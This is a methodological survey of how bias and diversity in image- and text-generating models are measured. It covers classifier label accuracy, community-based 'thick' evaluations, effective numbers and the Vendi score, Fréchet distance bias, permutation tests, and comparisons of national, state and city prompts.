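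The error rates are also estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews, and the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers recomputed the corrected share 10,000 times, randomly varying both the sample of papers and the error rates, so that the interval reflected both sources of uncertainty. This still assumes that the error rates measured on 164 pairs hold for all 65,704.

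### Checking the labeller

Some checks of a classifier's labels are very small. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), one of the researchers looked at 50 of 8,100 images and agreed with DeepFace about gender in 48. The Wilson interval for that agreement is 87% to 99%. This is enough to support the main finding, that DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men, because even if 13% of all the images were women mislabelled as men, the true share of men would still be about 63%. But 50 images are too few to show whether DeepFace makes more mistakes for some occupations or skin tones than for others, which we would need to know to compare them.

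In a larger check, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, prompted two image models for groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". The prompts covered eight combinations of race and gender. They kept only the images in which a detector found the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces, and checked three classifiers' labels against the wording of the prompts.

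| Classifier | Race correct | No usable race label | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

The middle column counts abstentions, which here are faces that the classifier put in a category the study didn't use, such as Middle Eastern or Latino. CLIP never abstained because its only options were the study's four races. The three classifiers agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.94 for both race and gender.

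These results are partly circular, because they assume that each picture matches its prompt. When it doesn't, a correct label counts as an error. A more serious worry is that a model prompted for "Black women" may produce unusually typical faces, which are easier to classify than the faces it produces for "nurses". Discarding images with the wrong number of detected faces probably removed some difficult cases too. Wei and colleagues measured FairFace's accuracy for race at 90% on photographs of real people, which is consistent with this worry, although the two tests used different categories. The high agreement doesn't rule out the problem, because the same faces may be easy for all three classifiers. CLIP's score is also weaker evidence because both image models use CLIP to encode the prompt. A safer check is to have people label a random sample of the pictures the study will count.

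### What the labels assume

The people in generated images are invented, so a label can record only how they look to somebody. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their results as the proportion of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces. The correction formula estimates only the share that the reference coders would have reported, and if those coders disagree, there is no single true share to estimate.

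Fixed categories add assumptions. In the LAION-400M study, human coders sometimes chose "unclear" or "mixed" for people whom the classifier had labelled male or female. Wei and colleagues started with separate categories for Indian and Latino faces, but FairFace was much less accurate on them, so they merged both groups with Middle Eastern faces into "Others". They also tested 19 human raters, who identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused the merged groups. Merging makes the labels more reliable, but a model that replaced every Indian face with a Latino one would get the same result. An evaluator studying farmers in India would need other evidence, such as clothing or setting.

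Keeping fixed categories is practical because the standard evaluators compare with often uses them. Mucher and colleagues took their categories from the US census so they could compare pictures with census figures.

### Searching for traits nobody listed

A labeller can count only the traits on its list, and the evaluator may not have thought of the most revealing ones. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, a method that searches for visual differences between two image models without a preset list.

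1. Both models generate three pictures for each of many prompts.
2. For a sample of the prompts, a vision-language model looks at a grid with one model's pictures in the top row and the other's in the bottom row. It lists traits that are more common in the top row.
3. CLIP scores the pictures for each trait. A prompt shows the difference if the first model's pictures score above a threshold and exceed the second model's by a set margin. CompCon ranks the traits by the share of prompts that show the difference.
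4. For each trait, a language model compares prompts that show the difference with prompts that don't, and describes what sets them apart.
5. The language model writes new prompts to fit the description, and both image models draw them. CompCon repeats the last two steps several times and keeps the description whose prompts most often show the difference.

To test CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues planted 60 known differences in sets of images. A judge gave a full point for naming the right trait and half a point for a related one. CompCon's top guess averaged 0.60, compared with 0.23 for a method that looked for distinctive words in image captions. In one case, where the planted trait was venetian blinds, the caption method produced "natural light" and CompCon produced "striped window blinds".

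With real models, CompCon found that PixArt tended to draw wet streets for prompts about loneliness, a detail few evaluators would have listed in advance. It also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew more African American people in media jobs than the model it was compared with.

CompCon can't find a trait that both models share. If both put turbans on every Indian farmer, it will report no difference. An evaluator could probably adapt it to compare one model's pictures of India and France, but the search would still miss whatever the vision-language model and CLIP don't detect.

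### Counting or interpreting?

Some researchers think counting would be a problem even if the lists were complete. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that most evaluations of cultural representation are "thin", and that judging what a picture means requires people who know the social world it shows. They take their terms from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's discussion of a wink, in which a thin description is that someone closed one eye, while a thick description includes what the gesture meant.

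They worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote image prompts about their own cultures, judged the results alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The participants raised five kinds of problem:

- *Incorrectness*: the models couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower properly.
- *Missingness*: pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach.
- *Specificity*: a sari looked northern Indian to someone who knew how Marathi saris differ.
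- *Coherence*: women at a press club in Pakistan wore jewellery as if for a picnic, although women go there to protest.
- *Connotation*: every Pakistani man had a beard, which participants associated with Western stereotypes.

A classifier could count the saris, jewellery and beards perfectly without detecting what was wrong with them. An evaluator who treated more hijabs as more diversity would even rate less diverse images of Kashmir as more diverse. A participant from Kashmir said that showing women in hijabs might add diversity elsewhere, but that in Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, diversity would also mean showing Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

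But workshops can't establish how often a model does something, because people can discuss only a small number of pictures. Some of the participants' complaints were about frequency. One objected that all the pictures of Pakistani women showed traditional dress, and suggested that one in four could show a woman from a modern society. The workshop gave a reason to check whether the model draws traditional dress nearly every time, but checking requires counting across many more pictures.

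People who interpret the pictures don't agree on a single standard either. Other participants in Pakistan wanted to keep the traditional dress, and debated whether pictures of their cities should leave out the electricity poles. Qadri and colleagues argue that an evaluation should record such disagreement. *Back to the Communities* (2025) likewise proposes a method that allows for uncertainty, disagreement and feelings about a picture. Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is slow and hard to scale, and recommend using it alongside thin methods, which suit factual questions such as the shape of a tower.

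*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to automate a community's judgement. The researchers worked with organisations for people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States. Each organisation assembled 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be depicted, and one representative then rated up to 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a vision-language model on each set of ratings and tested it on new pictures.

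They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. CLIP's scores were nearly unrelated to the representatives' ratings, at 0.02 to 0.13, and the same vision-language model without the training did no better, at −0.06 to 0.00. The trained versions reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. The best existing measure reached 0.15 to 0.34, and the trained versions' improvement over it was not statistically significant for any of the three groups.

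Since each trained model learned from one person, it can't reflect disagreements like those in the workshops. It also scores each picture separately, so a hundred pictures of the same blind teacher in the same classroom could all score high.

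## How is the spread of outputs measured and mapped?

To find out whether a hundred pictures all show the same scene, an evaluator has to measure the spread of the whole set, either by counting labels or by comparing the pictures with one another.

### Effective numbers

Shannon entropy, *H*, measures the spread of outputs that a labeller has sorted into kinds. OpenAI used it for its image generator. *H* rises when there are more kinds and when their shares are more even, but its values are hard to interpret. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for two equally common kinds, 1.39 for four and 2.08 for eight. Raising *e* to the power *H* converts these values back to 2, 4 and 8. The result is the *effective number*, the number of equally common kinds that would be as diverse as the outputs observed. OpenAI's average gender entropy of 0.27, on a scale where an even split scores 1, corresponds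 to an effective number of about 1.2 genders.

Ecologists developed effective numbers to compare the diversity of species. Their general formula is the *Hill number* of order *q*,

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

The order controls how much rare kinds count. Order 0 is the number of kinds. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is *e* to the power *H*. Order 2 is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², where Σ*p*ᵢ² is the chance that two outputs drawn at random are of the same kind.

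Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, treat the order as a view of what diversity means and recommend plotting diversity at every order. If one set's curve lies above another's at every order, that set is more diverse on any view. If the curves cross, which set is more diverse depends on how much rare kinds matter. An evaluator asking whether women farmers ever appear needs a low order, while one asking what users will usually see needs a higher one. Diversity is harder to estimate at low orders because it depends on rare kinds, which a small sample can easily miss.

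### Thirty pictures of Vienna

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna." They ran it in 30 separate sessions with each of five OpenAI image models, and in 30 more with GPT-4o, which rewrites the prompt and passes it to an image model. They recorded the landmark in the foreground of each picture.

GPT Image 1 drew St. Stephen's Cathedral 29 times and another church, the Karlskirche, once. Its effective number at order 2 is therefore

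1 / [(29/30)² + (1/30)²] = 1.07.

The numbers in this table come from the study's list of landmarks and exclude pictures in which the researchers could not identify a main Viennese landmark.

| Model | Pictures counted | St. Stephen's | Order 0 | Order 2 | Order 2, weighted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 30 | 18 | 4 | 2.41 | 1.84 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 30 | 19 | 4 | 2.09 | 1.64 |
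| GPT-4o with an image model | 30 | 21 | 6 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| DALL·E 2 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 1.90 | 1.61 |
| DALL·E 3 | 27 | 22 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| GPT Image 1 | 30 | 29 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o produced six different landmarks, the most of any model, but four of them appeared only once or twice and St. Stephen's appeared 21 times, so GPT-4o ranks below GPT Image 1.5 at order 2. Newer models weren't always more varied. GPT Image 1 had the least variety, although it came after both DALL·E models. Its successor, GPT Image 1.5, had the most at order 2.

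With only 30 draws per model, much of this ranking is uncertain. The standard error of the order-2 number, by a standard approximation, is about 0.5 for GPT Image 1.5 and 0.3 for GPT Image 1 Mini, so the 0.3 gap between them could easily be chance. The 1.3 gap between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 1 is much harder to explain by chance. The study used only one prompt, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold for "a street in Vienna" or for another city.

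The ten DALL·E 2 pictures left out of the table affect the result even more. Three were mosaics of several landmarks, two had garbled lettering such as "VIEEN", and five resembled buildings elsewhere, such as Milan Cathedral. If these ten count as one extra kind, DALL·E 2's order-2 number rises from 1.90 to 2.90 and it ranks first, as it does by Liu and colleagues' Hill numbers. If each counts as its own kind, the number is 4.09. But this extra variety comes from failures to draw Vienna. An evaluator should report such failures separately, because otherwise mistakes could raise a model's diversity score.

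### Allowing for similarity

A Hill number treats a cathedral and a church as being as different as a cathedral and an opera house. The *Leinster–Cobbold number* corrects for this with a similarity *z*ᵢⱼ for each pair of kinds, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. At order 2 it is

1 / Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each kind with itself. The sum is the average similarity of two outputs drawn at random. For other orders the formula is

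*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ(Σ *z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ)^(*q* − 1))^(1/(1 − *q*)),

with the inner sum over *j*. It reduces to the Hill number when different kinds have a similarity of zero.

Liu and colleagues calculated the similarity between landmarks using Wikidata, an online database that links things to the categories they belong to. They counted the links on the shortest path between two landmarks and set the similarity to 1/(1 + links). St. Stephen's is three links from the Karlskirche, which gives a similarity of 0.25, and four from the State Opera, which gives 0.20. For GPT Image 1, accounting for the similarity between its two churches lowers the effective number from 1.07 to 1.05.

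Similarity can only lower the number, because every positive *z*ᵢⱼ between different kinds adds to the sum in the denominator. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this among the properties that ecologists expect of any diversity measure. In Liu and colleagues' results, the Hill number is the larger of the two, although they write at one point that it is always the smaller.

They conclude that the models are considerably less diverse than the Hill numbers indicate, but much of the drop comes from the similarity scale they chose. No two landmarks have a similarity below 0.20, so even ten equally common landmarks would score at most 3.6, and adding more could never raise the score above 5. The scale is also crude. It makes the Danube as similar to St. Stephen's as the opera house is, and it gives Schönbrunn Palace and the Belvedere the minimum similarity of 0.20 although both are palaces.

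In the study's profiles, DALL·E 2 scores highest on the Hill number at order 2, while GPT Image 1.5 scores highest on the Leinster–Cobbold number. Liu and colleagues cite this disagreement as a reason to account for similarity, but the failed pictures are a likelier explanation. GPT Image 1.5 scores highest on both measures when the failed pictures are excluded, and DALL·E 2 does when they are counted as a separate kind.

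The finding that rewritten prompts vary more than pictures is also less certain than it looks. At order 2 and without similarity, GPT-4o scores 2.28 for prompts and 1.96 for pictures, and DALL·E 3 scores 1.81 and 1.46. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers labelled prompts and pictures differently, recording the first landmark named in a prompt but the foreground landmark in a picture. Thirteen rewritten prompts named the Danube first, yet it was never the main landmark in a picture. In four of the six GPT-4o sessions where the prompt named the Danube first, the picture featured St. Stephen's. This may be because a river is more likely to be named first in a description than to fill the foreground of a picture.

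### Comparing two sets of shares

Effective numbers ignore which kinds are common. A model that drew the opera house 29 times and the Karlskirche once would score 1.07, just like GPT Image 1. To compare what two models or prompts produce, an evaluator can use the *total variation distance*,

½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the shares of kind *i* in the two sets. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no kind in common.

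| Landmark | GPT Image 1 | GPT Image 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Stephen's Cathedral | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| Karlskirche | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Schönbrunn Palace | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Belvedere | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The differences add up to 22 pictures out of 30, and half of that gives a distance of 11/30, or 0.37. This means 11 of GPT Image 1's 30 pictures would have to change to match GPT Image 1.5's mix. At this distance, someone who knew both mixes and saw the landmark in one picture, equally likely to come from either model, could name the right model at most 68% of the time.

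### Measuring spread without labels

An evaluator can use *embeddings* to find differences that the labels don't capture. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model such as CLIP computes for each picture or text, so that similar items get similar lists. Evaluators usually compare two lists by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

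The simplest summary of a set is the average similarity over all pairs of outputs. It is easy to compute but changes little when outputs repeat. If one set has 100 outputs with nothing in common and another has 50 such outputs, each appearing twice, the average similarity is 0.01 in the first and 0.02 in the second, counting each output's similarity to itself. Average dissimilarity falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, although the second set has half as many distinct outputs.

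*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compares programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity, because most pairs of its molecules were unlike each other, but its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The *Vendi score*, the measure introduced in the paper, ranked it as the least diverse.

To compute the score, an evaluator puts the similarities between all *n* outputs in a table, divides every entry by *n*, and finds the table's eigenvalues. These are *n* numbers, none of them negative, that add up to one. Roughly speaking, each measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction. The score treats them as shares and converts their entropy into an effective number:

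Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ log *λ*ᵢ).

For two outputs with a similarity of *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The Vendi score is 2 if the outputs have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5. If outputs of the same kind count as identical and outputs of different kinds as unrelated, the eigenvalues are each kind's share of the outputs, and the score equals the Hill number of order 1. By this measure, GPT Image 1.5's landmarks score 3.0.

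Part of the problem with average similarity is its scale. Taking the reciprocal fixes this and gives the Leinster–Cobbold number of order 2, which is 100 and 50 for the two sets above. But the reciprocal still doesn't capture how traits occur together. Suppose two pictures of farmers have a similarity of 1 if they match in both gender and equipment, 0.5 if they match in only one, and 0 if they match in neither.

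| Pictures of farmers, in equal shares | Average similarity | Its reciprocal | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with tractors, women with oxen | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Men with tractors, men with oxen, women with tractors, women with oxen | 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 |

In the first set, gender predicts equipment perfectly, which could reflect a stereotype. Only the Vendi score distinguishes this set from the second. Friedman and Dieng make the same point with coloured shapes.

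Sets of five captions written by five people for the same photograph scored 4.88 on average, so nearly every caption was distinct. When a captioning model used a standard search for the likeliest sentences, its sets of five effectively contained only three distinct captions.

A high Vendi score isn't always good, since random noise would also score high. In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024), Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues changed an image model so that each new picture raised the Vendi score of the pictures so far. The prompts named an object and a region, such as a dog in Africa. The share of one set of real photographs that the generated pictures covered rose from 34% to 47%, but the share of generated pictures that resembled real ones fell from 41% to 35%, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. Also keeping the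 generated pictures close to two real example photographs raised the shares to 49% and 42%. An evaluator who reports a Vendi score should therefore also report whether the pictures are realistic and show what the prompt asked for.

The score can't exceed the number of outputs, so it is best to compare sets of the same size. The score also depends on the similarity measure. If an evaluator compares pictures pixel by pixel, a change in lighting may affect the score more than a change in who is shown.

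In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 measures of this type. They built sets of 10,000 items that varied in one way at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. A good measure should rank the sets in the correct order of diversity. On sentences from Wikipedia, a measure called graph entropy did best, with an average correlation of 0.88 with the true order, while the Vendi score reached 0.77. Average pairwise distance did worse than both on all three tests, and the researchers advise against using it.

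None of the measures responded to just one of the three changes, so a higher score alone doesn't show which change caused it. The ranking of measures also changed somewhat with the embedding model, and embeddings designed to capture writing style couldn't detect differences in topic. The tests used sets of 10,000 sentences, far more than most evaluators of representation collect, so the results may not apply to a small set such as 30 stories about farmers.

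### The Fréchet distance

The most common way to compare two large sets of images is the *Fréchet distance*. It summarises each set of embeddings by its mean *μ* and its covariance matrix *Σ*, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance is

‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½),

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term compares the average outputs and the second compares the spreads. With embeddings from the image classifier Inception, the measure is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID.

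When each picture is described by a single number, the formula becomes (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)². For example, pictures of farms could be scored for how wealthy the farm looks, with the reference photographs having a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. A model with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4 makes farms look too wealthy, and its distance is 4. A model with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 has the right average but too little variety, and its distance is also 4. Studies of representation that use this measure should report the two terms separately, because the total doesn't distinguish between these errors.

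Using both terms together can still miss a difference, because they use only means and covariances. If a model drew half its farms as very poor and half as very rich, its outputs could have the same mean and standard deviation as a set in which most farms fall in between.

The usual estimate is also biased upward in typical use. Even two samples from the same model will have slightly different means and covariances, so the estimated distance between them is above zero. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that the bias is substantial, particularly when embeddings have many dimensions. Inception embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, but 100 images can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so their estimated spread is zero in the other 1,949, whatever the model's true spread.

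Using the same number of images for each model doesn't correct for bias in FID estimates. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the bias depends on the model, so one model can score better than another just because its bias is smaller. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives examples in which the FID estimate usually ranks two distributions in the wrong order, and proves that FID has no unbiased estimator.

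To correct the bias, Chong and Forsyth estimate the distance at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) derives the leading part of the bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* once the number of images *N* exceeds the number of dimensions. If the distance is 40 with 5,000 images and 35 with 10,000, halving 1/*N* has removed 5 points of bias. About 5 points remain, so the corrected distance should be about 30. This extrapolation has no sound basis with 30 or 100 images per prompt, and effective numbers or pairwise distances are a better choice.

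### Is the difference more than noise?

Two sets of outputs nearly always differ a little, even if they come from the same prompt. A *permutation test* checks whether the difference is larger than chance alone would produce, and it works with any measure of distance.

1. Compute the average distance between outputs from different wordings, and subtract the average distance between outputs from the same wording.
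2. Pool the outputs, shuffle the labels that record which wording each came from, and repeat the calculation.
3. Do this thousands of times. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

If the wording makes no difference, the labels are arbitrary and the real result should look like the shuffled ones.

Suppose "one farmer in India" gives three tractors in ten pictures and "a farmer in India" gives none in ten. Let the distance between two pictures be 1 if only one has a tractor, and 0 otherwise. The average distance between pictures from different wordings is 0.30. Between pictures from the same wording, it is 0.47 for the first and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.23. The difference between wordings therefore exceeds the difference within them by 0.07. If the 20 pictures are randomly shuffled into two sets of ten, the excess is this large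 only when all three tractors land in the same set, which happens 21% of the time. Ten pictures per wording therefore provide little evidence that the wording matters. With 30 tractors in 100 pictures against none in 100, practically no shuffle would match the real result.

The same test can compare two models. The total variation distance between GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 1.5 was 0.37, while two sets of 30 pictures from a single model with their combined mix would differ by about 0.12 on average. One model produced 29 pictures of St. Stephen's and the other produced 18. Randomly splitting the 60 pictures into two sets of 30 would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tries, so the models almost certainly differ.

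A small p-value shows only that a difference probably exists, and with thousands of outputs even a trivial difference will produce one, so the evaluator still has to report the size of the difference. The shuffling must also follow the study's design. If France and India share the same paraphrases, the evaluator should keep each paraphrase's outputs together and randomly choose whether to swap its two country labels. With five paraphrases there are only 32 ways to do this. In a two-sided test, the real labelling and the one with every label swapped always give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value can't go below 2/32, or about 6%, however many outputs each prompt has. Reaching 5% takes at least six paraphrases.

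### Maps of the outputs

*Expressive range analysis* shows where the gaps in a set of outputs are, which a single number can't do. Video game researchers developed it to study programs that generate game levels. *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems* (Boucher, Smith and Telliel, 2024) describes three steps: collecting many outputs, scoring each on chosen measures, and plotting the scores. The original study scored levels from a generator called Launchpad on linearity (how closely the level's outline follows a straight line) and leniency (how forgiving the level is to the player). A plot of many levels shows which combinations the generator produces most often and which it never produces.

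For 100 invented pictures of farmers, a map might look like this.

| Equipment | Looks poor | Looks average | Looks well off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Animals | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Separate counts would show that 20% of the farmers have machines and 18% look well off. The map also shows that every farmer who looks well off has a machine. The empty cell for well-off farmers without machines doesn't prove that the model never draws them, since a true share of up to 3% could produce none in 100 pictures.

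Boucher and colleagues point out two difficulties in applying the method to prompted models. A level generator usually starts from random numbers and has one purpose, while a chatbot or image model can produce almost anything, so the map depends heavily on the prompts. Such varied outputs also make it harder to find measures that are meaningful for all of them. They suggest that evaluators could use human judgements as well as automatic scores, and could study how users get an output, including how many attempts they need. If women appear in 5% of a model's farmer pictures, a user who repeats the same prompt will need 20 attempts on average to get a picture with a woman in it.

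Text is harder to map because it has no obvious axes. One of the thirteen researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed wondered whether stories with different plots counted as similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The interviewees did not share a definition of "diversity" for text. Most judged it by reading, often five to ten outputs at a time, and found long lists overwhelming. One had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT, looking for rare behaviour.

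Reif and colleagues built GROVE to show many short texts at once. The program splits each text into words and links them in a chain. It then merges words from different texts if they are identical or have similar embeddings, with a penalty for words at very different positions, and joins unbranched stretches into phrases. Texts that begin alike share a path until they diverge, and they may join again later. GROVE draws a word larger when it appears in more texts. The merged graph contains paths that match no single text, such as the start of one story joined to the end of another, so GROVE draws every text as its own continuous line.

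The program can colour the lines by prompt, which makes it useful for comparing prompts that differ in the group they name. In one example, a model summarised the presidencies of Trump, Obama and Taft in one sentence each, many times. The summaries for Trump and Obama mostly shared the same opening phrase, and those for Taft varied more. In another example, a request for a Greek god or goddess kept producing Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing changed.

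Three experiments with online participants compared the graph with a plain list of the same texts. The texts described monsters and places for a fantasy game, and each participant used both displays.

| Task | Participants (analysed) | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 47 (36) | Graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 texts | 44 (26) | List | 6 points (2 to 10) |
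| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 (40) | List | 10 points (4 to 16) |

The brackets in the last column give 95% intervals. In the diversity task, participants were also about 11 seconds faster per question with the graph, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The analyses of the first two tasks excluded people who ran out of time on one of the displays, including 18 of the 44 people in the second task, so the results may not reflect how slower readers would do. In the diversity task, the set generated at the higher temperature was always counted as correct. But the two temperatures differed by only 0.1, so the lower-temperature set could sometimes have been more varied by chance.

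The list's advantage makes sense because many questions in the other two tasks asked for details such as which name appeared most often. A program can count names more reliably than a person using either display, but only after someone notices that names are worth counting. Reif and colleagues recommend combining the graph with the list, and 80% of participants liked the idea, but the experiments didn't test the combination. The graph works best for short texts with a similar structure. For a set of varied stories about Seattle, it was too tangled to read and showed only that the stories differed.

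## What do country, city and countryside prompts reveal?

"City versus country" can mean two different comparisons. The first compares prompts naming a nation with prompts naming places inside it, such as "a street in India" and "a street in Mumbai", to test whether the images for the nation cover what the model can draw for its parts. The second compares urban and rural prompts, such as "a home in a city in India" and "a home in a village in India", to test how the model depicts each setting and which one it shows when the prompt mentions neither. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because replacing "India" with "Mumbai" changes both the size of the place and the setting.

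The setting can also distort comparisons between nations. Suppose a model draws poor-looking homes in 60% of rural scenes and 10% of urban ones, for both India and France. If 80% of its Indian pictures are rural but only 20% of its French ones are, poor-looking homes will appear in 50% of the pictures of India and 20% of those of France. The whole gap comes from how often the model draws rural scenes for each country.

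### The mixture test

If a national prompt showed the whole nation, its outputs should resemble a weighted mix of the outputs for the nation's places:

p(image | nation) ≈ Σ *w*ₖ p(image | place *k*),

where the weights *w*ₖ add up to one. An evaluator can build the right-hand side by pooling pictures, so that a place with a weight of 0.2 supplies a fifth of the pool. A permutation test can then check whether the national pictures differ from the pool by more than chance.

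The weights depend on what a picture of a nation is supposed to show. Population weights reflect where a randomly chosen resident lives, and land area weights reflect what a randomly chosen spot looks like. Alaska has about a sixth of the land in the United States and about 0.2% of the people, so about 25 of 150 pictures would show Alaska if weighted by area, and probably none if weighted by population. The weights could also be based on what users expect. Someone making a holiday brochure about Egypt may want pyramids, though few Egyptians live within sight of them. But users' expectations come partly from stereotypes, so a model could match them and still mislead.

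Two checks work whatever the weights. For any trait, the share in a mix must lie between the lowest and highest shares among its parts. If skyscrapers appeared in 90% of pictures for "USA" and in at most 70% for any one state, no set of weights could produce the national result. A mix should also vary more than its parts do on average, because it includes the differences between places:

spread of the mix = Σ *w*ₖ (spread of place *k* + ‖*μ*ₖ − *μ*‖²).

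Here the spread is the sum of the variances of the numbers in the embedding, *μ*ₖ is the average embedding for place *k*, and *μ* is the average for the pool. If the places look different but the national pictures vary no more than those of a typical place, the national pictures lack some of the variation found across the places.

The test compares a model only with itself, so a model that drew every town wrongly could pass if its outputs for the national prompt repeated the errors in the right proportions.

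### No place, a continent, a country

Early studies started with prompts that named no place. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures of ten common things, such as a house, a road or a wedding, reflected their surroundings. Each person rated 80 pictures, half from prompts that named their country and half from prompts that named no country.

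| Raters' country | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Naming the United States in the prompt hardly changed the American ratings, which suggests that the default pictures already looked largely American. Naming Japan raised the Japanese ratings by 1.60 points. When the prompt named no country, ratings were higher in more populous countries (a correlation of 0.64) but had no relation to income per head.

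The study used DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, with only two pictures for each combination of thing, model and type of prompt. Adding raters makes the average rating of those pictures more certain, but it doesn't show what other seeds would have produced. The prompts that named a country also included the word "typical" (a "typical" house in Japan, compared with just "a house"), which may account for part of the gain.

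In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) ran something close to a mixture test, but with world regions and the countries in them. They prompted five image models for 27 objects, with each object named alone, "in" a region such as Africa, or "in" a country. For each region, they pooled pictures from three countries, keeping the total the same as for the regional prompt. They measured *coverage*, the share of real photographs from the region that had at least one generated picture close by in an embedding.

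For four of the five models, the pooled country pictures covered more of the real photographs in most regions than the regional pictures did. Prompts for a car in Africa produced almost only boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like surroundings. Naming African countries added sedans and more infrastructure, though most of the surroundings remained rural. Some of the gain in coverage may come from using three wordings instead of one. The researchers could have checked this by pooling three paraphrases of the regional prompt.

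Prompts that name a country can also produce a narrow range of pictures. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compared 250 generated pictures for each combination of object and country with real photographs. Many of the generated pictures looked like real ones, but almost none of the real photographs fell within the range of the generated set.

### Fifty states, fifty capitals and "USA"

Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, studied a single country, the United States. They completed the prompt "A photorealistic high-resolution street-view photo of" with each of the 50 states, each of the 50 state capitals and "USA". Two open models, FLUX 1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large, generated 150 pictures for each of the 101 prompts, using the same series of seeds every time.

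The researchers turned each picture into an embedding with DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, and computed the Fréchet distance between places. They then grouped the places by starting with each one on its own and repeatedly merging the two groups that, when combined, increased the variation within groups the least.

Many of the groups looked like regions. For FLUX, one contained Alaska, Colorado, Idaho, Montana, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming, whose pictures shared mountains, conifers and open roads. Another contained the desert states of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah. For Stable Diffusion, the desert group included California instead of Utah.

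The distances from "USA" varied about eightfold:

| | FLUX 1-schnell | Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Closest states | New Jersey 332, Michigan 404, Illinois 414 | Illinois 414, Minnesota 796, New York 829 |
| Farthest states | Hawaii 2,595, Alaska 2,143, Florida 1,989 | Arizona 3,353, North Dakota 3,207, Hawaii 3,140 |
| Closest capitals | Madison 409, Raleigh 468, Jackson 485 | Indianapolis 571, Austin 645, Boston 663 |
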